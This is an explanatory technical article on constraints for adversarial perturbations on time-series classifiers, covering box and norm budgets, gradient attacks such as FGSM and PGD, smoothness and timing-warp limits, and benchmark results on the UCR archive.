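# Constraints for Adversarial Perturbations on Low-Dimensional Time Series Data

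## Adversarial perturbations and the box constraint

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to make it give a wrong output. Most of the theory comes from image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that perturbations too small for a person to see could change the label a neural network gave an image. Such attacks also work on time series, such as heartbeats, engine noise or the path of a moving hand, but the usual limits on the size of the change come from work on images and suit these signals less well.

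A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time. With T time steps and c channels (such as one per sensor), it contains T × c numbers. A classifier assigns a label to the series, and a forecaster predicts the values that come next. For example, RDocumentation's *ecg200*, the manual page for a small public dataset, lists 200 electrocardiogram (ECG) traces of one heartbeat each, 133 from normal hearts and 67 showing a myocardial infarction (a heart attack). Each trace has one channel and 96 time steps. A classifier labels a trace "normal" or "infarction", while a forecaster might use the first 72 values to predict the other 24. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, also 96 numbers long, to the trace x, and the model receives x′ = x + δ.

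To say how large δ is, researchers use a norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in wide use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance, and the ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed. If an attacker raises all 96 values of a heartbeat by 0.01, the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation δ is 0.01, the ℓ2 norm is about 0.098, and the ℓ0 norm is 96. A single spike of 0.098 at one time step has the same ℓ2 norm, but when plotted it looks like a glitch, while the raised heartbeat looks unchanged. None of the three norms depends on the order of the changes, so shuffling the 96 entries of δ leaves them all the same,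 even though order matters in a time series.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training a model means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the output for input x gets further from the correct label y. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes x to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each of the 96 values, the direction in which to push it and how much the push would matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept only the directions. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the same amount ε in a single step:

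$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For a linear model no perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε does more damage. A neural network bends, so the gradient at x becomes a poor guide further out, and several small steps usually beat one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the repeated version as projected gradient descent (PGD):

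$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size and 𝒮 is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The symbol Π stands for projection: if the step lands outside the allowed set around x, replace the result with the closest point inside it. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" is there because it descends on the loss with its sign reversed.)

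This example shows the second step of an attack on a five-value series with one peak. The values must stay between 0 and 1, the budget ε is 0.10 and the step size α is 0.06. The gradient signs are invented.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| After the first step | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Sign of the gradient | + | − | + | + | − |
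| After moving by 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.06 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Clipped to within 0.10 of x | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Clipped to between 0 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The perturbation is now (0.10, −0.10, 0.05, 0, 0), with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.10, an ℓ2 norm of 0.15 and an ℓ0 norm of 3. Projection only required clipping each value separately, which takes very little computation and is one reason box constraints are so popular. However, the original series rose from 0.10 to 0.30 before the peak, and that rise is gone in the perturbed series. Clipping values separately cannot prevent this, because each value is within its own limits.

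### Two limits with one name

The last two rows of the table apply different limits, and the literature calls both of them a box.

The range box is the fixed interval that every input value must lie in. Carlini and Wagner use "box constraint" in this sense, for the condition 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 that makes a perturbed picture a valid picture. The budget box is the set of inputs in which every value lies within ε of the original, also called the ℓ∞ ball; Goodfellow and colleagues call it the "max norm box". Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, put both into one clipping rule for pixels stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255:

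$$\min\{255,\; X+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X-\varepsilon,\; X'\}\}.$$

Pixels have a built-in range box. An 8-bit file stores only brightness values from 0 to 255, and any combination of them displays as some picture, even if it is only static. Using a range box therefore assumes that the limits are known and fixed, and that anything between them is a valid input. A heartbeat signal has such limits only because of the recorder. PhysioNet, a repository of medical signals, lists one ECG database as having 16-bit resolution over a range of ±16.384 millivolts. The main spike of a normal beat is commonly a millivolt or two high, so this box allows spikes far taller than a heart produces. Many pipelines then apply z-normalisation, which rescales each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This moves the recorder's limits to different values for each trace, so the traces no longer share a range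 box.

A budget box rests on the stronger assumption that moving any value by up to ε, in any combination with the others, leaves the input's meaning unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues first justified this by hardware precision. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. By the same reasoning, the budget for the ECG recorder would be half a microvolt. Published attacks use budgets well above sensor precision, which researchers justify by human perception instead. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at or below 16 out of 255 in most of their experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Mądry and colleagues likewise chose their set of allowed perturbations to represent visual similarity, and left better measures of it to later work.

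Normalisation is also a problem for the budget box, because a box drawn around a z-normalised window always contains inputs that no signal could produce, however small ε is. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, a study of a classifier at the particle-physics laboratory CERN that reads windows of beam-loss measurements. The proof is that changing a single value gives the window a mean other than 0 or a standard deviation other than 1, and normalisation never produces such a window.

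### Few values, and few ways to vary

"Low-dimensional" can mean that an input has few values. In this sense, time series are much lower-dimensional than photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, while the heartbeat has 96. A skeleton pose with 25 joints and three coordinates per joint has 75, and CERN's two-channel window has 630 × 2 = 1,260. The shortest series attacked in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) has 24 values, and a recording of engine noise attacked in the same paper has 500.

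"Low-dimensional" can also mean that an input varies in only a few independent ways, even if it contains many numbers. A pure sine wave sampled a thousand times has three: its height, frequency and starting point. In the skeleton, 24 bones connect the 25 joints, and fixing each bone's length removes one degree of freedom, leaving 51 of the original 75. Z-normalisation removes two degrees of freedom per channel. In a heartbeat, neighbouring samples are nearly equal, and the heights, widths and timing of a few waves account for most of the shape. Real heartbeats therefore fill only a thin region of the 96-dimensional space of possible traces. This region is called the data manifold.

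Data can be low-dimensional because each input has few values or because the inputs vary in few ways, and neither implies the other. Photographs of one cup on a turntable have 150,528 values each but vary only by angle, while 24 readings of pure static have few values but 24 independent ways to vary. The box constraint allows perturbations in as many independent directions as the input has values, so for a smooth signal most of those directions lead off the data manifold.

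### Access and scoring

An attacker's options depend on what they know about the model, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists knowledge alongside goals and capabilities in its terminology for attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's gradients, which FGSM and PGD require, while in a black-box attack they see only its outputs. Carlini and Wagner point out that a black-box attacker can narrow this gap by querying the hidden model, training a substitute on its answers, attacking the substitute with full access, and applying the result to the original model.

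Attack success rate and robust accuracy summarize the outcome of an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the output becomes wrong or, in a targeted attack, becomes the label the attacker wanted. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and constraint. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 heartbeats correctly and an attack on those 90 makes 27 of the labels wrong, the success rate is 30% and the robust accuracy is 63%. Forecasting models don't output labels, so calculating a success rate for them requires a further choice, such as how large an error counts as wrong.

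Fink and colleagues note that robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because an attack can miss an adversarial perturbation that exists. It is hard to know how much PGD misses. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient methods would not do much better, but this evidence covers only images and budget boxes. The score also depends on the constraint, since shrinking the set of allowed perturbations can only help the model. Success rates of 30% under one constraint and 60% under another therefore don't necessarily mean that the attacks differ.

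### What a constraint is for

Researchers limit the perturbation δ so that the true label stays the same, the perturbed signal could occur, and an attacker could produce it. These are separate conditions, and a perturbed heartbeat recording can meet any one of them while failing another. People tend to treat them as one condition for small changes to photographs.

A model that changes its answer when the true label changes has made no mistake. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines two opposite failures by comparing the model with an oracle, an ideal judge of the true label. In the familiar failure, the model's output changes although the oracle's label does not, and in the reverse case, the oracle's label changes but the model's output does not. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*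 (2020) describes algorithms that find the reverse case inside ordinary norm balls, so a small budget does not guarantee an unchanged label. In a heartbeat trace, for example, a rise of about 0.1 millivolts in the stretch after the main spike is one of the usual signs of an infarction. A budget box of that width around a normal trace therefore contains a realistic trace that a cardiologist could rightly call abnormal.

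Adding a jitter of a few hundredths of a millivolt that flips direction at every sample makes an ECG unrealistic without changing its label. A cardiologist would still make the same diagnosis, but hearts do not produce such a pattern, and a recorder's filters would remove much of it.

Whether an attacker could produce the signal depends on the attacker's access to the data. Kurakin and colleagues observe that someone who must work through a camera cannot set individual pixels. Similarly, someone editing a stored ECG file can choose all 96 values freely, but someone causing electrical interference near the patient cannot. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sort attackers by the limits on what they can change. Some must make changes nobody can detect next to the original. Some need only preserve the content, like a pirate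 streaming a boxing match, whose viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. Others need an input that looks real on its own, and some face no limit at all. A fraudster who alters heartbeats to claim insurance money faces no limit if only software reads the file, but needs a believable trace if a doctor checks it. Gilmer and colleagues complain that papers on defence mostly assume tiny perturbations without identifying an attacker who would be limited to them. This complaint applies less at CERN, where there is no attacker and the perturbations represent noise in the equipment and the beam, so the question is whether the noise could take that form.

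A person can look at a rotated picture and confirm that its class is the same, but cannot easily do so with an altered time series. Ismail Fawaz (2020) makes this point in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* about data augmentation, which alters training examples to make new ones.

### How the box reached time series

Szegedy and colleagues had posed the search for an adversarial image as a box-constrained problem: find the smallest perturbation that changes the label, with every pixel of the result between 0 and 1. The box was the range box. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of the image attacks, repeats that condition. In 2019 Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, citing the survey, defined an attack on a time series classifier f as a "box-constrained optimization problem" as well:

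$$\min_{X'} \|X' - X\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(X') = \hat{Y}', \;\; f(X) = \hat{Y}, \;\; \hat{Y} \neq \hat{Y}'.$$

It contains no box constraint. Their iterative attack, borrowed from Kurakin and colleagues, also omits the range limits, clipping each value to between X − ε and X + ε but not to between 0 and 255. Dropping these limits was reasonable, since the series in a mixed collection share no natural range, but it left the budget box as the only restriction. They chose ε = 0.1 "heuristically", following the image papers, and ran the attacks on the 85 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard benchmark collection. A budget of 0.1 is a tenth of the full range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1, but on a z-normalised heartbeat it is a tenth of a standard deviation at every time step, whether on the steep side of the spike or on the flat line between waves.

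## Mathematical reasons why boxes fit short, smooth series poorly

The budget of 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues adopted from image work affects a short series differently, because the attacker has fewer values to change. A box also limits each value separately, so it allows perturbations that would never occur in a smooth signal. Simple models make both points precise.

### Fewer values to change

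Suppose a model computes a linear score w·x from d input values and chooses the label by whether the score exceeds a threshold. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no value may move by more than ε, then

$$|w \cdot \delta| \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon \|w\|_1.$$

The attacker reaches this limit by moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, as FGSM does. All d contributions then add up, whereas most would cancel under random noise of the same size.

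Networks with d inputs usually start training with random weights of variance 1/d, which keeps the score on the same scale regardless of d. A typical weight is then about 1/√d in size, so ‖w‖₁ is about d × 1/√d = √d, and the attacker can change the score by about ε√d. For a colour image with 150,528 values, √d is 388, and for a series with 60 values, it is 7.7. The attacker therefore needs an ε about 50 times as large on the series to change the score by the same amount.

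This factor assumes a linear score, weights that follow the 1/√d rule, thresholds equally far from typical scores, and inputs in the same units. Pixels and z-normalised series have different units. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 is about 0.02 standard deviations, and the equivalent budget for the 60-value series is about one standard deviation. A budget of 0.1 standard deviations on the series is equivalent to about a tenth of one brightness level on the image.

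Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to d because they did not account for weights shrinking as inputs are added. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) corrected this to √d and extended the argument to deep networks. To a first approximation, an attack within a box of budget ε raises the loss by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, which takes the place of ‖w‖₁. The paper proved that at the start of training this norm grows as √d in ordinary feedforward networks, almost regardless of architecture.

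The proof assumes random weights, so the researchers tested trained networks separately. They enlarged CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel photographs to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The gradient norm still grew as √d and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on unperturbed images stayed the same. Training on PGD examples weakened the link and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

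In this experiment, vulnerability rose with the number of values, even though copying pixels adds no new ways for an image to vary. The equivalent for a series would be recording the same heartbeat at a higher sampling rate. But more values do not necessarily make a model more vulnerable. A model that averages its input, with every weight equal to 1/d, has ‖w‖₁ = 1 at any length.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large images to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks on three image collections and measured the mean squared change needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this change fell about 6-fold from 64 to 400 pixels for photographs of food, and over 20-fold for AI-generated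 images, where the task was to name the generator. The number of values grows 39-fold between those sizes, so if the necessary ε fell as 1/√d, its square would fall 39-fold. The √d rule therefore overstates the effect for these networks. Most of these robust networks had trained on PGD examples, which fits what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw. Among undefended networks on the AI-generated images, the fall ranged from 8-fold to about 130-fold, so √d is only a rough trend.

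It is still unclear why attacks become easier as the number of values in an input grows. One popular explanation is that in a space with many dimensions, nearly every point lies close to a boundary between classes. The theorems behind this explanation assume that each class spreads fairly evenly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class fills and found that its share of the space shrinks at least exponentially with the number of values, so the theorems do not apply to such images. Attacks still became easier, and the study does not establish whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks is responsible. The effect should carry over to networks that process time series if network design causes it, but may not if it comes from the statistics of photographs.

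The trend also may not hold for very small inputs. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized three sets of small images and found that robustness first rose with image size and then fell under every attack they tried except Carlini and Wagner's. They suspect that networks overfit when the images are tiny.

### Attacks confined to a few directions

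Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, kept the input the same size and let PGD change it only within a random subspace V, such as a random subset of the pixels. For a budget in the ℓp norm with p > 1, the success rate depended on the budget and the subspace only through the quantity

$$\varepsilon \left(\frac{\dim V}{d}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \text{where } \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

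For a budget box, q is 1, so an attacker who controls a tenth of the values needs ten times the ε. In the linear model, this is because the attacker adds up |wᵢ| only over the values they control, which on average gives a tenth of ‖w‖₁. For an ℓ2 budget, q is 2 and the factor is √10, or about 3.2. The pattern held for networks trained on three image datasets.

This scaling is steeper than √d because the network stays the same. An attacker who controls 60 of an image's 150,528 values needs an ε about 2,500 times as large as one who controls them all. A model built for 60 inputs starts with larger weights, which reduces the factor to 50. Godfrey and colleagues ask whether a sensor that records 50 values is less of a concern than one that records 5,000. By the √d argument, an attack on the shorter signal needs ten times the ε.

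Requiring perturbations to be smooth also confines them to a few directions. If ten smooth shapes covered all realistic changes to a 96-value heartbeat, the formula would give an ℓ2 budget about three times as large. But the formula applies to random subspaces, and a model trained on heartbeats may react most strongly to those ten shapes.

None of these experiments used time series. The bound ε‖w‖₁ holds for any linear score, and the theorem about random weights covers networks that slide filters along a series or across an image, but not recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time. The size of the trained weights depends on the data, so the factor of 50 is a reason not to copy ε from image papers, but it does not determine which ε to use.

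### Neighbouring values that move together

In a smooth signal, each value largely determines the next. The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed fraction φ of the last one plus fresh Gaussian noise:

$$x_t = \varphi\, x_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e_t) = 1 - \varphi^2.$$

This amount of noise keeps the variance of x at 1 and makes the correlation between neighbouring values equal to φ. For a series of 100 steps with φ = 0.99, one possible perturbation is a constant shift that raises every value by 0.1, and another is a sawtooth that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1. Both perturbations have an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of √(100 × 0.01) = 1, so any budget box or ℓ2 ball that allows one also allows the other.

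The Mahalanobis distance does separate them. It is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the series, and it measures a change against how much the data vary in that direction. For this series its square is

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta \;=\; \delta_1^2 + \sum_{t=2}^{100} \frac{(\delta_t - \varphi\,\delta_{t-1})^2}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

Each term in the sum compares the change at one step with the change that the previous step would lead one to expect. With 1 − φ² = 0.0199, the two results are

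$$\text{shift: } 0.01 + 99 \times \frac{(0.1 - 0.099)^2}{0.0199} \approx 0.015, \qquad \text{sawtooth: } 0.01 + 99 \times \frac{(0.1 + 0.099)^2}{0.0199} \approx 197.$$

Unperturbed series from this model have an average squared distance of 100 from their mean, and about one in a thousand has a squared distance above 150. Adding the shift raises the average to 100.015, too small a change to detect. Adding the sawtooth raises it to 297, so a detector that computed only the squared distance would catch nearly every series perturbed this way.

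The sawtooth is an extreme example, but a typical perturbation from FGSM would not look much better. If the signs of its 100 changes fell at random, the squared distance would average 98.5. The gap depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between neighbours | Constant shift of 0.1 | Random signs, ±0.1 (average) | Sawtooth of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 9.4 | 18.8 |
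| 0.99 | 0.015 | 98.5 | 197 |

With no correlation, the three are equally plausible, so it doesn't matter that a box ignores the order of the values. At a correlation of 0.99, the overall level of the series accounts for about 73% of its total variance and the sawtooth direction for less than 0.01%. Rescaling ε at each time step would not help, since every step already has variance 1.

A smaller ε does not solve the problem either, because the sawtooth would need an amplitude below 0.0009 to come as close to real data as the shift does, and a box that small would also rule out the shift. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports this trade-off on UWave, a dataset of hand gestures. The perturbations needed an ℓ2 norm below 0.08 to get past a detector trained on normal series, and adding an ℓ2 limit cut the attack success rate from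 48.7% to 18.5%.

Ding and colleagues attribute this to the data manifold, since even a small perturbation can move a series off it. They also argue that series are easier to protect in this way than images because the manifold of series has fewer dimensions. The formula they cite does not support that argument. In it, the share of the manifold that adversarial examples cover is proportional to (2π/(D−d))^(d/2), where d is the dimension of the manifold and D is the dimension of the surrounding space. When D is large and d is much smaller than D, this share rises as d falls.

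Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, used the Mahalanobis distance to constrain attacks on tabular data such as credit applications, where the number of dependants is correlated with age. They replace ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where Ω is derived from the inverse covariance matrix, and scale δ down whenever a PGD step leaves the allowed set. For Gaussian data, they prove that this limit is directly related to how probable the perturbed inputs are. The distance is only a rough guide for heartbeats, which are not Gaussian, because a single covariance matrix cannot properly describe a spike that comes a little earlier in one trace than in the next.

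Smoothness can also make a model easier to attack within a box. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses a classifier for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. The classifier in effect measures changes by Mahalanobis distance, while the attacker is limited by the ℓ2 norm, so a small change in a direction in which the data barely vary has a large effect on the classifier's output. The paper proves that, for a given total variance, the attack does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions, which is far from true of a smooth series. This works against the protection that a short series gets from having few values, because the √d argument assumed weights of a typical size, and a classifier that relies on low-variance directions can have much larger ones.

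### Limits on the range of each value

A range box does not rule out these perturbations. Many sensors have no natural limits to build one from, and limits like the ECG recorder's are too wide to exclude much.

Series with several channels can also mix units. A motion sensor may record acceleration in metres per second squared and rotation in radians per second, and a single ε for both has no physical meaning. Channels with the same unit can still differ in scale. Fink and colleagues use data from two beam-loss monitors with different variances. They point out that a shared budget would affect the lower-variance channel more, so they set each channel's budget in proportion to its standard deviation.

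Even with good limits, almost every series inside a range box is noise. The autoregressive series above rarely leaves the range from −3 to 3, and in about 96% of cases no step between neighbours is larger than 0.5. If 100 values are instead picked uniformly at random between −3 and 3, each value after the first has at most a one in six chance of landing within 0.5 of the one before. The chance that all 99 do is at most (1/6)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Volume estimates by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show that photographs also fill a tiny share of their range box. Attacks on images therefore rely on the budget box to keep the result looking like a photograph, but the budget box is poor at keeping a smooth series looking smooth.

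### The case for keeping boxes

A box takes little compute to apply and is easy to reproduce, and two attacks on the same dataset with the same ε are directly comparable. Comparisons across datasets are weaker because, by the √d argument, a budget of 0.1 changes the score about 4.6 times as much on a 500-value engine recording as on a 24-value series.

The best argument for boxes is that they are a cautious choice. If no perturbation in a box changes the model's output, the model is robust to every realistic perturbation inside it, and nobody has to work out which ones are realistic.

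This requires the classifier to be robust to every perturbation in the box, and a failed attack does not show that it is. A proof would show this, but Fink and colleagues note that the tools for such proofs do not handle z-normalisation well, because it computes a mean and standard deviation from the input being attacked. A successful attack on the box is also hard to interpret, because the perturbation may never occur in practice. Fink and colleagues' classifier looked far less robust under a plain box than under a model of the actual noise.

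Defending the whole box can also make a classifier ignore useful features. In the two-class model of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, training against an ℓ2 attacker makes the classifier less sensitive to low-variance directions, even when those directions help distinguish the classes. If a small, quick notch in a heartbeat distinguishes two conditions, a model trained this way may learn to ignore it.

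The argument from caution also holds only if the box contains the realistic changes. It does contain small additive ones, such as sensor noise, a slight offset or slow drift. At CERN, for instance, the modelled noise has a fixed maximum in each channel, so a box with those limits contains all of it.

A small change in timing can move a series outside the box. When delayed by one step, the five-value series from the PGD example, (0.10, 0.30, 0.95, 0.20, 0.15), becomes (0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.95, 0.20). The peak has the same height and shape, but the fourth value has changed by 0.75, so a box with ε = 0.10 excludes the delayed series. Widening the box to 0.75 would include it, but would also include a flat line at 0.525, which is within 0.425 of the original at every step. A classifier that was robust on the wider box would have to give the peaked series and the flat line the same label. Even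 for the very smooth autoregressive series, a one-step delay typically changes each value by 0.14, which is more than the usual budget.

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives a five-value example in which a small time delay raises the ℓp distance from 0.2 to 1.4. It recommends dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that can match each value with a slightly earlier or later one before comparing the two series. The DTW distance between the original and delayed series is only 0.05.

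Their method also extends a guarantee for an ℓ2 ball of radius r to warped series, but only if r exceeds a quantity R, which combines how far each value lies from the highest and lowest of its neighbours. For the five-value series, with shifts of up to one step, R is about 1.26. A series of five zeros is only 1.03 away from the original, so a model with that guarantee would give the same prediction with or without the peak. Flatter series have a smaller R, and the guarantee can be useful for them.

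Liu and colleagues attacked anomaly detectors with DTW-limited perturbations on four datasets and scored the detectors by F1, which penalises both missed anomalies and false alarms. A defence certified for an ℓp ball did better than no defence on three of the datasets and slightly worse on the fourth (0.672 against 0.694). The attack budget was larger than the average certified radius, so the result does not contradict the certificates, but it shows that robustness within an ℓp ball only partly carries over to warps.

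A limit on DTW distance allows the perturbations that the box wrongly excludes, but it still allows the ones that the box should exclude. The DTW distance is never larger than the ℓ2 distance, because matching each value with the one at the same time step is always a permitted alignment. A DTW limit of a given size therefore allows everything that an ℓ2 ball of that size allows, including the sawtooth.

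## Benchmark experiments with box limits and with smoother or more local perturbations

Most experiments on these constraints use the UCR archive, a public collection of single-channel series. Its 2015 version has 85 datasets and its 2018 version has 128. The data include heartbeats, engine noise, household electricity use and spectrographs of food, which are ordered by wavelength instead of time. Each dataset has a fixed split into training and test series, so results from different groups are comparable. Some datasets are small, such as GunPoint, which has 50 training series and 150 test series.

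Researchers usually train a network on the training series, perturb the test series, and report the drop in accuracy and the size of the perturbations. The archive has no standard test of realism, so researchers who want more natural perturbations each use their own measure.

### Box attacks on the archive

In 2019, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, on each of the 85 datasets. With ε = 0.1, FGSM cut its accuracy by 43.2% on average. The basic iterative method (BIM) cut it by 56.9%. On spectrographs of Spanish and French cured ham, BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21%. The same perturbed series also lowered the accuracy of a second network with a different architecture, by 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for BIM.

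Short series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, with 24 values per series, was the second-hardest dataset for both attacks, and the example plotted in the paper needed an ε of at least 0.3. On the 500-value engine recordings, BIM cut accuracy by 70.2% with an ε of only 0.1. The √d argument predicts that shorter series are more robust, but length was not the only factor, because three simulated datasets were also among the six hardest. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suspect that people designed those classes to look clearly different, so small changes are not enough to make a classifier mix them up.

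The budget box is still a standard baseline. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the generator G, to output a perturbation δ = ε · sign(G(x)) in one pass, which avoids computing gradients for each new series. The paper compares one-step and iterative versions with FGSM and ten-step BIM on three UCR datasets, whose series have 144 to 235 values. The budget was an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3 to 0.4, three to four times the 2019 value. The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of test series whose predicted label changed. The classifiers include LSTM, a recurrent network, PatchTST, a transformer, and ResCNN, a convolutional network.

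| Dataset | Classifier | FGSM | BIM | GENADA | Iterative GENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
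| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |

BIM had the highest rate in six of the nine rows, even though the GENADA columns show the best of several generator designs. The generator's main advantage is speed. All four attacks used the same norm and the same range of budgets, but their results differed widely. On GunPoint, FGSM changed ResCNN's label for 6.4% of series and BIM for 98.9%. Against the LSTM on PowerCons, BIM's rate was only 11.3%, while iterative GENADA's was 67.4%, so BIM's low rate was a failure of the attack and provides little evidence of how robust the LSTM was.

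A box with ε = 0.3 can contain real series from another class. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, found that a dataset of chlorine concentrations has series of different classes within an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 of each other. Such a pair differs by at most 0.3 at every time step, so each series lies inside the other's box. They saw similar overlaps in most of their other eight datasets.

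### Smoothing the perturbation

Baronov and colleagues note that FGSM and BIM often leave visible high-frequency artefacts. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had already described these as sawteeth and spikes in *Time series adversarial attacks* (2023). They attribute the sawteeth to clipping, which after enough steps leaves many of the changes at +ε or −ε. The perturbation zigzags between these two limits where the gradient's sign alternates between neighbouring time points.

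Their alternative has no box. It minimises

$$-\mu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha \|\delta\|_2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} |\delta_i - \delta_{i+1}|,$$

where the first term rewards moving the classifier's output probabilities away from their original values, the second penalises large perturbations and the third penalises differences between neighbouring changes. All three weights were 1 in the main experiments. For a series of 100 values, a constant shift of 0.1 has a third term of 0, while a sawtooth of ±0.1 has 99 × 0.2 = 19.8. However, a sudden jump of 0.1 costs exactly as much as the same rise spread over ten steps, so the penalty discourages sawteeth but tolerates steps.

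To measure the result, they use a different formula, the average squared second difference:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_t (x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1})^2.$$

This does separate the two cases. On a flat line, the jump contributes 0.02 to the sum and the gradual rise only 0.0002.

Pialla and colleagues attacked InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier, on all 128 datasets of the 2018 archive. The smooth attack succeeded about as often as BIM, and its perturbations had a smaller ℓ2 norm on most datasets. However, BIM had to keep each change within ε = 0.1, while the smooth attack had no such limit. The same attack without the smoothness term is a cleaner comparison, and it succeeded more often on almost every dataset, by a margin that depended on the dataset. Raising λ also lowered the number of successes on the two datasets where they varied it.

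Pialla and colleagues then trained a small network to tell perturbed series from originals. It was right 62.0% of the time for BIM and 54.5% for the smooth attack, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the attacks is small, and detection worked much less well than the autoregressive example suggested, where a simple distance would catch nearly every sawtooth. The researchers expect a deeper network to do better. A sawtooth is also harder to detect in a noisier series than in one from that very smooth model.

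In the one series from a beef dataset plotted for every attack, only the smooth perturbation was hard to see, even though it had the largest ℓ2 norm.

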